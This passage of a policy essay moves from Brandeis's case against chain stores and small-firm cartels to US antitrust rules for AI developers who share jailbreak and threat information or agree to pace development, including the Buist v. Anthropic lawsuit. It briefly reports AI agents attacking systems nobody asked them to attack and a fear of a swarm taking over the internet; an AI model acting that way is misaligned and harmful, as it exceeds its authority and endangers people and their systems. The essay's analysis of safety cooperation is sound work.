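Gerald Berk, a former student of McCraw's, replied that McCraw had exaggerated Brandeis's naivety and ignored his political case against concentrated power. In Berk's account, as Mehrotra describes it, Brandeis found a third way between populists who wanted to break up large companies and progressives who wanted to regulate them. Technology did not determine how firms had to organize, and a firm that learned its real costs might find that it could do well without growing, as some printers did. Berk shows that McCraw's two categories left out a useful policy. But McCraw's main objection was never to comparing costs, and Berk's best examples do little to justify laws that fixed prices.

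Laura Phillips Sawyer, the historian who studied the California druggists, comes closer to defending those laws. She argues that trade associations became intermediaries between citizens and the state and took on public regulatory work. The druggists' association surveyed its trade and proposed rules, which a state board was supposed to review. In her view, fair trade's supporters cared about more than efficiency, so McCraw was wrong to dismiss them as ignorant of economics. She doesn't claim this settles whether fixed retail prices were a good idea. The druggists' association did public work, but it also wrote rules that suited its members.

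### Florida's tax on chain stores

Brandeis made his political argument most fully in a dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Liggett v. Lee* (1933). A 1931 Florida law charged $5 a year for a licence to run one shop, and the fee for each additional shop rose with the number a company owned. An owner with more than 75 shops paid $40 for each shop beyond the 75th, or $50 if its shops were in more than one county. Thirteen companies sued. The Court allowed the state to charge more to owners of more shops but struck down the surcharge for operating in several counties.

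Brandeis would have upheld the whole law. He argued that a state did not have to let corporations trade within its borders, so it could charge them what it liked for the privilege. He then explained why a state might want to discourage large ones. For most of American history, states had limited how large a corporation could be. New York capped capital at $100,000 for some businesses in 1811, and its general limit was $5 million until 1890. Brandeis described a race among states "not of diligence, but of laxity", in which the leading industrial states dropped their limits because firms could incorporate somewhere more permissive, such as New Jersey.

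This history partly answers McCraw, because it shows that changes in the law, as well as machinery, made giant companies possible. It doesn't explain why those companies outsold smaller firms once the law allowed them.

By 1933, Brandeis wrote, some 200 corporations controlled about a quarter of the nation's wealth. Five of the companies suing Florida were among them. Together they ran 19,718 shops, and one of them ran nearly 16,000. He saw nothing in the Constitution to stop Florida's citizens from acting on a belief that chains were turning independent tradesmen into clerks and draining the life from small towns, and that people needed to share in the responsibilities of business to develop the abilities that liberty requires.

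The argument is strong because it would hold even if the chains charged less and had no monopoly. The companies argued that independent shops were already matching them by buying and advertising together. Brandeis accepted this but replied that the state's power to act did not depend on economic need. He also praised cooperation as a better escape from corporate control than state regulation or state ownership. Florida's fees heavily favoured cooperation. A company with 100 shops across several counties paid $3,365 a year, while 100 independent owners who cooperated paid $500 in total.

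Lamoreaux suggests that policy should focus on what large firms do, so that it doesn't penalize firms whose power comes from innovation. That would not have answered the objections Brandeis raised in *Liggett*, because a chain could treat everyone fairly and still replace a hundred owners with managers. In 1912 he had opposed legal limits on size as such, but in 1933 he wrote that a state could limit the size of a business as it limits the height of buildings. This supports the size reading of Brandeis, although he was deciding whether a state may set such limits, not whether it should.

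The same distinction shows the dissent's main weakness. Brandeis had figures on giant corporations in general but offered little evidence of what chain stores had done to any town in Florida. He needed only to show that citizens could reasonably hold these fears, but a voter deciding whether to support the tax would need to know whether they were justified.

### What the chains did, and what the laws did

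Brandeis wrote that the law's aim, "at the highest", was to eliminate corporate chains, though Hovenkamp (2023) complains that he did not acknowledge that one purpose of such taxes was to drive the chains out of business. Hovenkamp has a better case on monopoly, because chains made only about 4 percent of all retail sales in 1921 and 20 percent in 1929, and they competed with one another. Even A&P, the largest grocery chain, had only about 14 percent of national grocery sales in the 1930s and no more than 20 percent in any region.

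The evidence also favours the chains on price. The Federal Trade Commission finished a long investigation of them in 1935 and attributed many of their advantages to lawful savings, such as combining wholesale and retail work and not offering credit or delivery. It warned that removing those advantages by law would destroy "the public advantage represented by lower prices". The American Antitrust Institute (2018) quotes a history of the commission, which describes a report concluding that the chains' ability to buy cheaply endangered the survival of small businessmen. These findings are compatible, because lower prices were the main threat to the small shops.

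Twenty-six states passed laws against chains between 1931 and 1937. A fee like Florida's was probably too low to save many independents. For a shop with sales of $50,000 a year, $33.65 is less than 7 cents on every $100, which a chain could easily absorb. Iowa tried a heavier tax that rose with a company's total sales, but the Supreme Court struck it down in *Valentine v. Great Atlantic & Pacific Tea Co.* (1936), with Brandeis and Benjamin Cardozo dissenting. Representative Wright Patman of Texas then proposed a federal tax, which opponents called a "death sentence" and Congress never passed. It would have multiplied a chain's tax by the number of states where the chain operated, so Woolworth would have owed $49,000 a year for each shop beyond its first 500.

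Patman had more success with the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, which limited suppliers' freedom to charge large buyers less than small ones. The Act applied only to sales, so although an independent baker might break the law by giving A&P a special discount, A&P could buy the bakery and supply its own shops at any price it liked. Brandeis had warned in 1913 that restricting contracts favours companies large enough to do without them, and this law had that flaw even though Congress passed it to help small shops.

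It is less clear whether independent ownership makes towns better places to live. In the 1940s the anthropologist Walter Goldschmidt compared two farm towns in California. Dinuba, which had mostly small farms, had more shops, schools, parks and civic groups than Arvin, where the farms were large. Dinuba was also the older town, which may explain part of the difference. Stephan Goetz and Anil Rupasingha reported in 2006 that Walmart stores reduced social capital in American counties, using a measure that included voter turnout and the number of local associations. But Art Carden, Charles Courtemanche and Jeremy Meiners found little effect in a 2009 study that used surveys of individuals.

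The chain taxes might provide a better test, because states adopted them at different times. Researchers could first check whether a state's tax left it with more independent shops. If it did, they could see whether voter turnout and membership in local groups held up better there than in similar states without a tax. If the tax made no difference to the number of independent shops, researchers could not use it to test the shops' civic value.

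### The politics of small firms

Brandeis feared the political power of big companies, but Hovenkamp argues in ProMarket that associations of small firms can be just as powerful and do more harm, because a cartel often does nothing useful while a dominant company usually does some good along with the bad. Hovenkamp's main example is the National Association of Retail Druggists, which represented 90 percent of American retail pharmacies and became the most powerful trade association of its time by winning fair-trade laws.

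The Robinson-Patman Act is another example. Patman admitted that his committee had left the drafting to Henry Teegarden, the lawyer for a national association of wholesale grocers. The hearings relied on independent grocers and their representatives. Congress did not ask the Federal Trade Commission to testify, although the commission had just spent years studying the chains.

The ice industry shows how an association can use the law to keep out newcomers. Oklahoma required anyone who wanted to sell ice to get a licence by proving that the public needed another seller. The law was the work of a national association whose members produced 84 percent of the country's commercial ice. When the Supreme Court struck it down in *New State Ice* (1932), Brandeis dissented, reasoning that ice plants had heavy fixed costs and that the state could try to prevent wasteful duplication. As Hovenkamp points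 out, the same could be said of any industry with fixed costs. The licence is also hard to reconcile with Brandeis's concern for people who wanted to run their own businesses, since it protected existing owners from new competitors. It could not protect them from the electric refrigerator, which the association's president had already called a "menace" in 1922.

Hovenkamp adds more recent cases. A Virginia bar association set minimum fees for routine legal work. North Carolina's dental board stopped non-dentists from whitening teeth. Petrol retailers got states to ban self-service pumps, and one study found that the bans raised prices by 3 to 5 cents in Oregon and New Jersey. Car dealers have fought Tesla's direct sales to customers.

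These examples show that small firms can capture a legislature, but not that they do more political harm than giant firms. Hovenkamp knows of no study that compares the two. He relies on court cases about anticompetitive laws, where associations appear much more often than dominant firms. But there are far more associations than dominant firms, and a company that gets its way in a private meeting, as U.S. Steel did with Roosevelt, may never appear in such a case. A fairer way to compare them would be to take a sample of state laws that restrict competition, find out who lobbied for each one, and estimate how much each law cost buyers.

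Small firms' political influence can also be seen as a strength. Adelstein quotes the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who argued in 1942 that eliminating small and medium-sized firms would weaken support for private property and free contracts, partly because their owners had so many votes. Those votes also helped pass the Robinson-Patman Act, so anyone who wants small owners to have strong political influence has to accept that they will sometimes use it against their customers.

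### Independence and its price

Adelstein calls people like Brandeis "autonomists" because they valued independence and responsibility above producing more goods. They saw low prices as part of the threat to independence, because large firms used them to take customers from small ones. Brandeis wrote in 1922 that "the great developer is responsibility" and that workers should eventually take full responsibility for running businesses. He valued better pay and more leisure mainly because they gave people more opportunity to develop. McCraw complained that small firms meant high prices, but an autonomist could agree and still think independence was worth the higher prices.

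Laws to protect shops, however, were a poor way to achieve this ideal. They preserved the owner's independence, but everyone else who worked in the shop remained an employee. Hovenkamp notes that large firms have paid higher wages than small ones for a century, so some clerks may have been better off in a chain. Cooperatives run by their workers fit the aims Brandeis described in 1922 better than family shops do.

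Brandeis came to blame consumers for the victory of big business. In private letters he called them "servile, self-indulgent, indolent, ignorant". Adelstein thinks people had simply shown that they preferred cheap goods, and Hovenkamp says they were expressing their preferences through where they shopped. But people's shopping choices are an unreliable guide to what kind of town they want.

Suppose each of a town's 1,000 families saves $20 a year by shopping at a chain but would pay $30 a year to keep the independent shops. One family's shopping won't decide whether the shops survive, so every family goes to the chain, the shops close, and each family ends up $10 worse off. In a second town, families save the same $20 but would pay only $10 a year to keep the shops. They also go to the chain and the shops close, but each family ends up $10 better off. The chain's sales are the same in both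 towns, so no one can tell from them which town would benefit from a tax on chains.

A direct vote is better evidence, and in a 1936 referendum Californians rejected a tax on chain stores, though the chains had campaigned heavily against it. Even a fully informed vote would not settle the matter for everyone, because a majority that chose to keep the old shops would also raise prices for the neighbours who could least afford it.

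## What antitrust protection remains for exchanges among AI developers

The hardwood mills wanted to share their prices and inventories. The companies that train the most capable AI models are far larger, and most of what they now share concerns how their models can fail or be misused. The two federal antitrust agencies used to publish conditions under which they would normally not challenge information exchanges among competitors. They withdrew those conditions in the last few years and have not replaced them, though this matters less for safety information than it first appears.

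### What the developers share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta are also members. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that every member had agreed to share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards
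- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model
- "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help someone develop a biological weapon

The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year settling the scope of the agreement with its members' experts and lawyers. According to its *Progress Update* of February 2026, members had since exchanged information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Only members took part, although the Forum planned a trial with other frontier developers. Brandeis defended the lumbermen's reports because isolated mills knew less than large companies, but the Forum's arrangement gives the largest companies information that small developers lack.

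OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models directly in 2025, but only models already released to the public. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) explains that such tests can expose dangerous behaviour that a developer has missed in its own model.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", which is training a model on the outputs of someone else's model against its owner's terms of service. Suppose a laboratory sends 50,000 questions to each of three developers through hundreds of accounts. Each developer may see only ordinary customers, but the pattern is easier to spot if the three compare the accounts' network addresses. The companies have both commercial and safety reasons to share this information,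 because copied models compete with the originals and may lack their safeguards.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists proposals that go further: reports of accidents and near misses, shared computing power for safety tests, and agreements to pause development when a test reveals a serious danger. Their legal risk varies a great deal. A rival learns almost nothing about prices or output from a jailbreak report. A warning about what an unreleased model can do may also reveal when it will go on sale, and an agreement to pause development is an agreement about output.

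### The old safe harbors

A safe harbor is a set of published conditions under which the agencies say they will normally not challenge an arrangement. But the Justice Department has said it may still challenge conduct that meets those conditions.

The safe harbor for exchanging information came from health care. In 1996 the Justice Department and FTC's *Statement of Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission Enforcement Policy* allowed competing providers to join written surveys of their prices or their staff's pay. A third party, such as a trade association or a university, had to manage the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each published statistic had to draw on at least five providers, none of which could account for more than 25 percent of it on a weighted basis. The figures had to be combined so that nobody could identify any one provider's prices or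 pay. Companies in many other industries used these conditions as a guide, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Joins DOJ and Withdraws Policy Statements Governing Information Exchanges* (2023).

In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration among competitors that included two more safe harbors. The general one covered collaborations with no more than 20 percent of each affected market, counting the members' shares and the joint venture's share together. The other, for joint research, ignored market shares and applied if at least three independent research efforts outside the collaboration had the assets and the incentive to do closely similar work. Neither safe harbor covered agreements that were illegal per se.

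Suppose five developers make up an entire market, and a survey weights each one's data by its market share.

| Safe harbor | Five developers with 20 percent each | One with 40 percent, four with 15 percent each |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 survey conditions | All five can take part | Fails: the largest exceeds 25 percent, and without it only four are left |
| 2000 general zone | Fails: any two have 40 percent | Fails: even two of the smaller ones have 30 percent |
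| 2000 research zone | Any two can work together, since three remain outside; a group of three or more fails | The same, because shares don't count |

An arrangement that failed these tests was not necessarily illegal. The agencies would simply have looked at it more closely.

The real market is harder to judge. The research zone would have covered a project joined by all six Forum members only if three outside developers were doing closely similar work. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and Chinese laboratories such as Moonshot might count. But a White House official has said that Moonshot distilled an Anthropic model to develop one of its own, and an agency might doubt that a company that copies American research would do that research itself if the Americans did less.

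Safety data that met the 1996 conditions would have been almost useless. The conditions covered surveys of prices and pay, where old averages can still be informative. A jailbreak report has to identify the vulnerable model and arrive before attackers exploit the flaw, so an anonymous average from three months ago would not help. Developers therefore lost very little when the agencies withdrew this safe harbor.

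The 2000 guidelines were more useful, mainly for their advice outside the safe harbors. They acknowledged that joint research often requires companies to share technology and know-how. They said the agencies worried more about prices, output, costs and business plans than about less sensitive subjects, and more about current and future plans than about the past. They also suggested precautions, such as keeping marketing staff out of a research project. A developer's lawyer could have relied on this advice to approve an exchange of jailbreaks.

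The guidelines would not have helped with a pause. In one of their examples, three battery makers could each introduce a battery that lasts a hundred years, but they agree not to because they would earn less if all three sold it. The agencies said they would probably challenge that agreement as illegal per se.

### Three withdrawals

The Justice Department withdrew the 1996 statement in February 2023, along with two other statements on health care. It said that the industry had changed and that the statements were "overly permissive" on subjects such as information sharing. The model of collusion applied earlier to the hardwood mills gives some support to the second reason. With *d* = 0.99, up to eight equal firms could keep prices high even if they learned of price cuts three months late. The minimum of five contributors was therefore a weak safeguard unless the averages hid who had cut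 prices.

The FTC voted 3–0 that July to withdraw the 1996 statement, also calling it outdated. Until then, the FTC had still officially accepted the conditions, even though the other agency had withdrawn its support for them five months earlier.

On December 11, 2024, the two agencies jointly withdrew the 2000 guidelines. They said the guidelines omitted important later court decisions and relied on policy statements that were outdated or withdrawn. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024), the agencies also said in their joint statement that the guidelines did not account for artificial intelligence or pricing algorithms and risked "creating safe harbors that have no basis in antitrust statutes". They advised businesses to consult the statutes and case law.

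The FTC voted 3–2 to approve this withdrawal. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, agreed that the commission should revisit its guidance from time to time but objected to doing so 40 days before a new president took office. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, complained that withdrawing the guidelines without a replacement left businesses "grasping in the dark".

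Holyoak's objection is the stronger one for AI developers. In a separate statement, Bedoya listed the court decisions that the agencies had cited. They were *Alston*, on college athletes, *American Needle*, on football teams' licensing, and cases about oil companies, fast-food workers and airlines. None was about exchanging safety information, so a lawyer who followed the agencies' advice would have found little guidance in them on sharing information about jailbreaks.

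### The inquiry of 2026

Ferguson had become chairman of the FTC by February 23, 2026, when it and the Justice Department opened a public inquiry into whether businesses needed new guidance on collaboration between competitors and what it should cover. DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026) describes the aim as updated guidelines that promote certainty and competition.

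Most of the main comments favoured some guidance. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026) urged the agencies to keep the key themes of the 2000 guidelines and update them with newer cases and economic research. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, cited Holyoak's and Ferguson's complaints about the gap. American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* called for the agencies to address artificial intelligence and information exchange but warned against rules so detailed that they would stifle useful cooperation.

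Several commenters asked specifically for guidance on AI security. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, they included the research organization RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which usually opposes regulation.

Officials have said little about what they will do. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was open to "creative solutions". He said only that the division monitored such things when asked in April about the developers' work against distillation. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* quotes a senior American official as saying enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

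The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). No new guidelines had been reported by early December 2026. In November, most of the antitrust experts the Chamber asked about AI safety opposed a special exemption, but many wanted guidance or quicker answers to companies' questions. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

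### The routes that remain

A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently expects to challenge the plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Just Security objects that these answers often take months, while a newly discovered flaw needs attention within days. The answers also don't stop states or private plaintiffs from suing.

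The delay is a serious problem if researchers need permission for each conversation, but much less so if the developers submit a standing set of rules for review once. In 1996 the agencies promised to answer questions about health-care surveys within 90 days of receiving the necessary information. The Forum took about a year to work out its agreement, so a review with a similar deadline would have fitted easily into that time. In its announcements, the Forum mentions legal protections and antitrust compliance, but not a review letter.

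The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research more lasting protection. It requires courts to judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of the usual triple damages. Felstead thinks well-drafted safety projects could qualify, because the Act covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. The assessment in Just Security is more skeptical, because companies have to notify the government of a formal arrangement and urgent security work is often informal.

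Both are probably right, but about different activities. OpenAI and Anthropic could draw up a written agreement for a year-long programme of testing each other's models, but a researcher who calls a counterpart about a jailbreak found that morning will not have drafted one. The Act also excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect an agreement to pause development.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is better suited to urgent warnings. It lets private companies exchange information about cyber threats, or defences against them, for cybersecurity purposes without breaking the antitrust laws. The agencies had already said in 2014 that antitrust law should not obstruct such exchanges.

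The 2015 Act plausibly covers the network addresses of people trying to steal a model. It is much less likely to cover a finding that a model can help design a pathogen, which is a danger even without a break-in. Felstead sees some merit in applying the Act to AI research, while Just Security says the Act doesn't cover the current risks. The Act lapsed in October 2025, and Congress revived it only temporarily the following month, so a developer has to confirm that it is in force before relying on it.

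The Defense Production Act of 1950 could protect a wider range of agreements, but developers cannot use it without the government. Section 708 has long let the president or delegated officials arrange voluntary agreements among companies to meet a threat to national defence. The Attorney General must consult the FTC's chair and find that no agreement less harmful to competition would work. Companies then have a defence against antitrust suits over what they do under the agreement. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let companies coordinate supplies of medical goods during the pandemic.

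The oil companies in *Socony* said officials had known about their buying, but they lacked this kind of formal approval. Such approval also gives the antitrust authorities a say, which the codes of 1933 largely did not. But the government has to want the agreement, and the threat has to concern national defence. That might cover agreements about a model that helps people build weapons, but probably not most ordinary safety research.

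Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave developers more room than the debate over an exemption suggests. This is right for sharing information about jailbreaks and threats, but much less convincing for agreements to delay a model.

### Whether legal fear stops exchange

Most of the evidence that antitrust law deters developers from coordinating on safety is testimony. Anthropic asked the government in 2024 for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination were lawful. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often blame their companies' lawyers. It also quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that, without guidance or a safe harbor, cautious lawyers would be unlikely to allow much contact between ordinary employees of rival companies.

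These statements call for some scepticism, because developers would benefit from antitrust protection whether or not they need it. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubts the developers' sincerity. The Just Security article discloses that its writers helped develop a bill that would provide such protection. Felstead, who favours reform, concedes that the fears may not be well founded, although an unfounded fear can still stop people from sharing.

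The timing of the exchanges also counts against the strongest claims. The agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines in December 2024, and all six Forum members signed their agreement within four months. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models later in 2025, and the work on distillation followed in 2026. The lack of guidelines did not prevent these exchanges, though it may have made them narrower or slower.

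Rivalry could explain much of the remaining reluctance. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only released models because they feared regulators, but neither would want to show a competitor its next product even without antitrust law. Just Security accepts that competition and personal rivalries also limit cooperation but maintains that legal fear is a central cause.

The best evidence is testimony from Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director. According to Just Security, he said that members had to be "fairly conservative" even in discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. Rivalry is a weak explanation, because all the members lose when someone copies their models. More caution about countermeasures also makes legal sense. Comparing signs of copying is an exchange of technical information,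 whereas agreeing on a response could mean refusing the same customers or limiting the release of a model. Meserole has an interest in looser rules too, but his claim that members had not discussed countermeasures is specific, and other members could confirm or deny it.

In 2014 the agencies found that some companies hesitated to share information about cyber threats because lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. Congress passed the 2015 Act partly because the agencies' reassurance had not removed the uncertainty. This precedent makes the AI developers' complaint more believable, although it doesn't show how much more they would share if the law were clearer.

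When a researcher at an AI developer asks to contact someone at a rival company, the legal department could record the subject, the decision, the reason and how long the decision took. An outside auditor could then see how often lawyers refused requests on antitrust grounds and how often managers refused them to protect trade secrets. If trade secrets accounted for most refusals, new antitrust guidance would change little.

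Small developers may have more to fear than the Forum's members. Just Security points out that start-ups have less money for legal review, and they have no part in an agreement that the largest companies' lawyers have already approved. The Forum's planned trial with outsiders could help show how much the cost of legal review keeps small developers from sharing. If they readily join once someone else has done the legal work, that cost was probably a large part of the reason. If they still stay out, they may have other reasons, such as not wanting their largest competitors to learn where their models are weak.

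## Whether the tradition could accept safety agreements among AI developers

A developer that warns its rivals about a jailbreak can still train and sell whatever it likes, but developers that agree to slow down together each give up part of that freedom. Anthropic's chief executive called for such a slowdown in September 2026, and six days later four subscribers sued. Brandeis never faced an agreement like this, so anyone who applies his conditions to it has to argue by analogy.

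### The call for a slower pace

In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, use "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given country build AIs above a certain level of capability. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes it from a pause because a paced industry could speed up again whenever its safeguards allowed. Leicht also complains that nobody knows how pacing would work in practice.

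Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, took up the idea on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and gave two reasons. The first was that AI was now speeding up AI development, and progress might outrun anyone's ability to control it. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

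The plan had three steps. First, each developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this at once. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that parts of the second step were "legally challenging" and needed government support. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Amodei thought certain safety conversations would require a narrow antitrust waiver.

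Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said two days later that his company did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, wanted no part in an AI version of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel.

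Congress was already considering a smaller exemption. A July bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect developers who share information about threats (Mills 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year, before negotiations. As of early December, there was no report that it had become law. Even if enacted, an exemption for sharing threat information would not have covered an agreement to limit the rate of progress.

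The Trump administration was hostile to the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. On September 15, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, in what he called his personal opinion, that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The regulation would keep newcomers out while the exemption let the existing companies coordinate. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption, although Amodei had asked for a narrow one.

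Ferguson had good reason to be suspicious, as Oklahoma's licensing law for ice makers shows. His objection is much weaker against an exemption that only lets companies warn one another about attacks, because such an exemption would not make it harder for anyone to enter the market.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18 in a federal court in northern California. They allege that the companies agreed with one another, as competitors, to slow the improvement of their products, in violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. The injury they claim is that slower progress makes a paid subscription worth less, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

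Suppose an upgrade would be worth $5 a month to a subscriber, and the agreement delays it by three months. The subscriber loses $15, and triple damages come to $45. Ten million such subscribers could claim $450 million, enough to worry a company's lawyers even if the plaintiffs will probably lose.

The plaintiffs rely entirely on press reports and executives' public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and OpenAI's response as an acceptance. They argue that the talk of a waiver proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one proves intent. They do not claim that the safety fears are fake, and under the per se rule the companies' motives would not matter.

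The plaintiffs' case is weakest on whether there was an agreement. Two executives can say in public that everyone should slow down without promising each other anything. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a developer that pauses on its own raises little antitrust concern. Lehane's remark is better evidence, but several weeks of joint work on tests or security would also explain it. The plaintiffs still have to show that a developer held back because a rival promised to do the same, and that subscribers got worse models as a result.

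The argument about the waiver could also do harm, because companies will stop asking for permission in public if courts treat the request as a confession. Brandeis wanted companies to cooperate openly, but openness carries legal risk. The hardwood association sent its reports to the Justice Department and still lost its case.

*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) listed the suit on October 3 as a proposed class action with no certified class. No ruling had been reported by early December.

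### What to do before Congress acts

Felstead argues that the law should allow AI developers to pause together. If one developer stops alone, the only result is that another takes the lead. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, but no developer paused, and none could be confident that the others would follow.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme that deals with this problem, and Felstead uses it to show how the legal risk grows as the commitment becomes more binding. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk, but some may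 not pause. If they sign a contract to pause, a court may condemn it as a bare restriction on output. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still stop another's work.

Felstead doubts that a court would accept safety as a justification after the engineers' case of 1978, though a court might be more lenient when a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who are not customers. Felstead wants the agencies to explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. A statute requiring developers to stop at certain capability thresholds would be even better, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead does not want a general exemption for AI developers.

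Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, give an antimonopoly answer. Writing in the *Washington Monthly* on October 7, they call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". But they want safety talks to continue, and they propose a structure for them until Washington has "real leadership". In practice this is fairly close to Felstead's position, since all three writers reject a broad exemption, accept some talks between rivals, and look to the government for a lasting answer. They disagree mainly about whether the companies need more legal protection in the meantime.

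Some evidence supports the charge of a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The leader has the most to gain from an agreement that freezes everyone's position. But Anthropic also promised to admit outside evaluators whether or not its rivals did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) went on in November to propose laws that would also bind Anthropic, including a government power to block risky training. Amodei can be sincere about the danger and still propose remedies that suit Anthropic. Courts applying antitrust law don't have to decide which motive is stronger, since Brandeis held that good intentions could not save a harmful rule.

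Other critics of monopoly want to change the market itself. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) favour regulating AI in advance, with an emphasis on market structure. The Open Markets Institute (2025) asked the White House for fairer competition. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests structural separation, which might bar cloud computing companies from also making AI models.

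These measures would reduce private power, but they could make a voluntary slowdown harder because more companies would have to trust each other. Four developers form six pairs, while twelve form 66. Anyone who wants many independent developers therefore has more reason to want a safety law that binds them all. One of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November also preferred regulation in advance.

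### Brandeis's conditions applied

The table applies Brandeis's six conditions to four agreements among the largest developers and to a fifth among small ones. The common tests would be public, and developers would report accidents to a shared body. The fixed wait would require each developer to hold a finished model for 60 days before selling it. The coordinated pause would require all of them to stop training above some level of capability until they agreed it was safe to continue. The small developers would pool test results and computing power to keep up with the large ones.

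| | Sharing threats and vulnerabilities | Common tests and incident reports | Fixed wait before release | Coordinated pause | Small developers' pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members stay independent | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Partly: they give up the decision to train | Yes |
| Public | Only after the flaw is fixed | Yes | Yes | Terms yes, proof of compliance only in part | Yes |
| No coercion | Yes | Yes, if untested rivals can still sell | Yes, if members can leave | Doubtful | Yes |
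| No dominance | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Purpose beyond price | Yes | Yes | Yes, if testing needs the time | Yes, but hard to verify | Yes |
| Public supervision | Easy to add | Easy to add | Needed to set the length | Needed to start and end it | Light supervision is enough |
| **Size reading** | Acceptable if small developers can join | Acceptable if small developers help write the tests | Reject | Reject | Accept |
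| **Conduct reading** | Accept | Accept | Accept with supervision | Reject without a public authority | Accept |

AI developers are only partly independent of one another because some of the large companies have a stake in their rivals. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. Brandeis objected to similar ties between U.S. Steel and the railroads.

Brandeis's preference for publicity needs adjusting when companies share vulnerabilities, since publishing a jailbreak would tell attackers how to use it. The companies could first share it with any developer able to keep it secret, then publish it after fixing the flaw. Without wide access, the exchange could give its members an advantage over other developers. ProMarket warned that a defensive security coalition connected with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could become a front for a cartel, and recommended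 asking the Justice Department to review the coalition.

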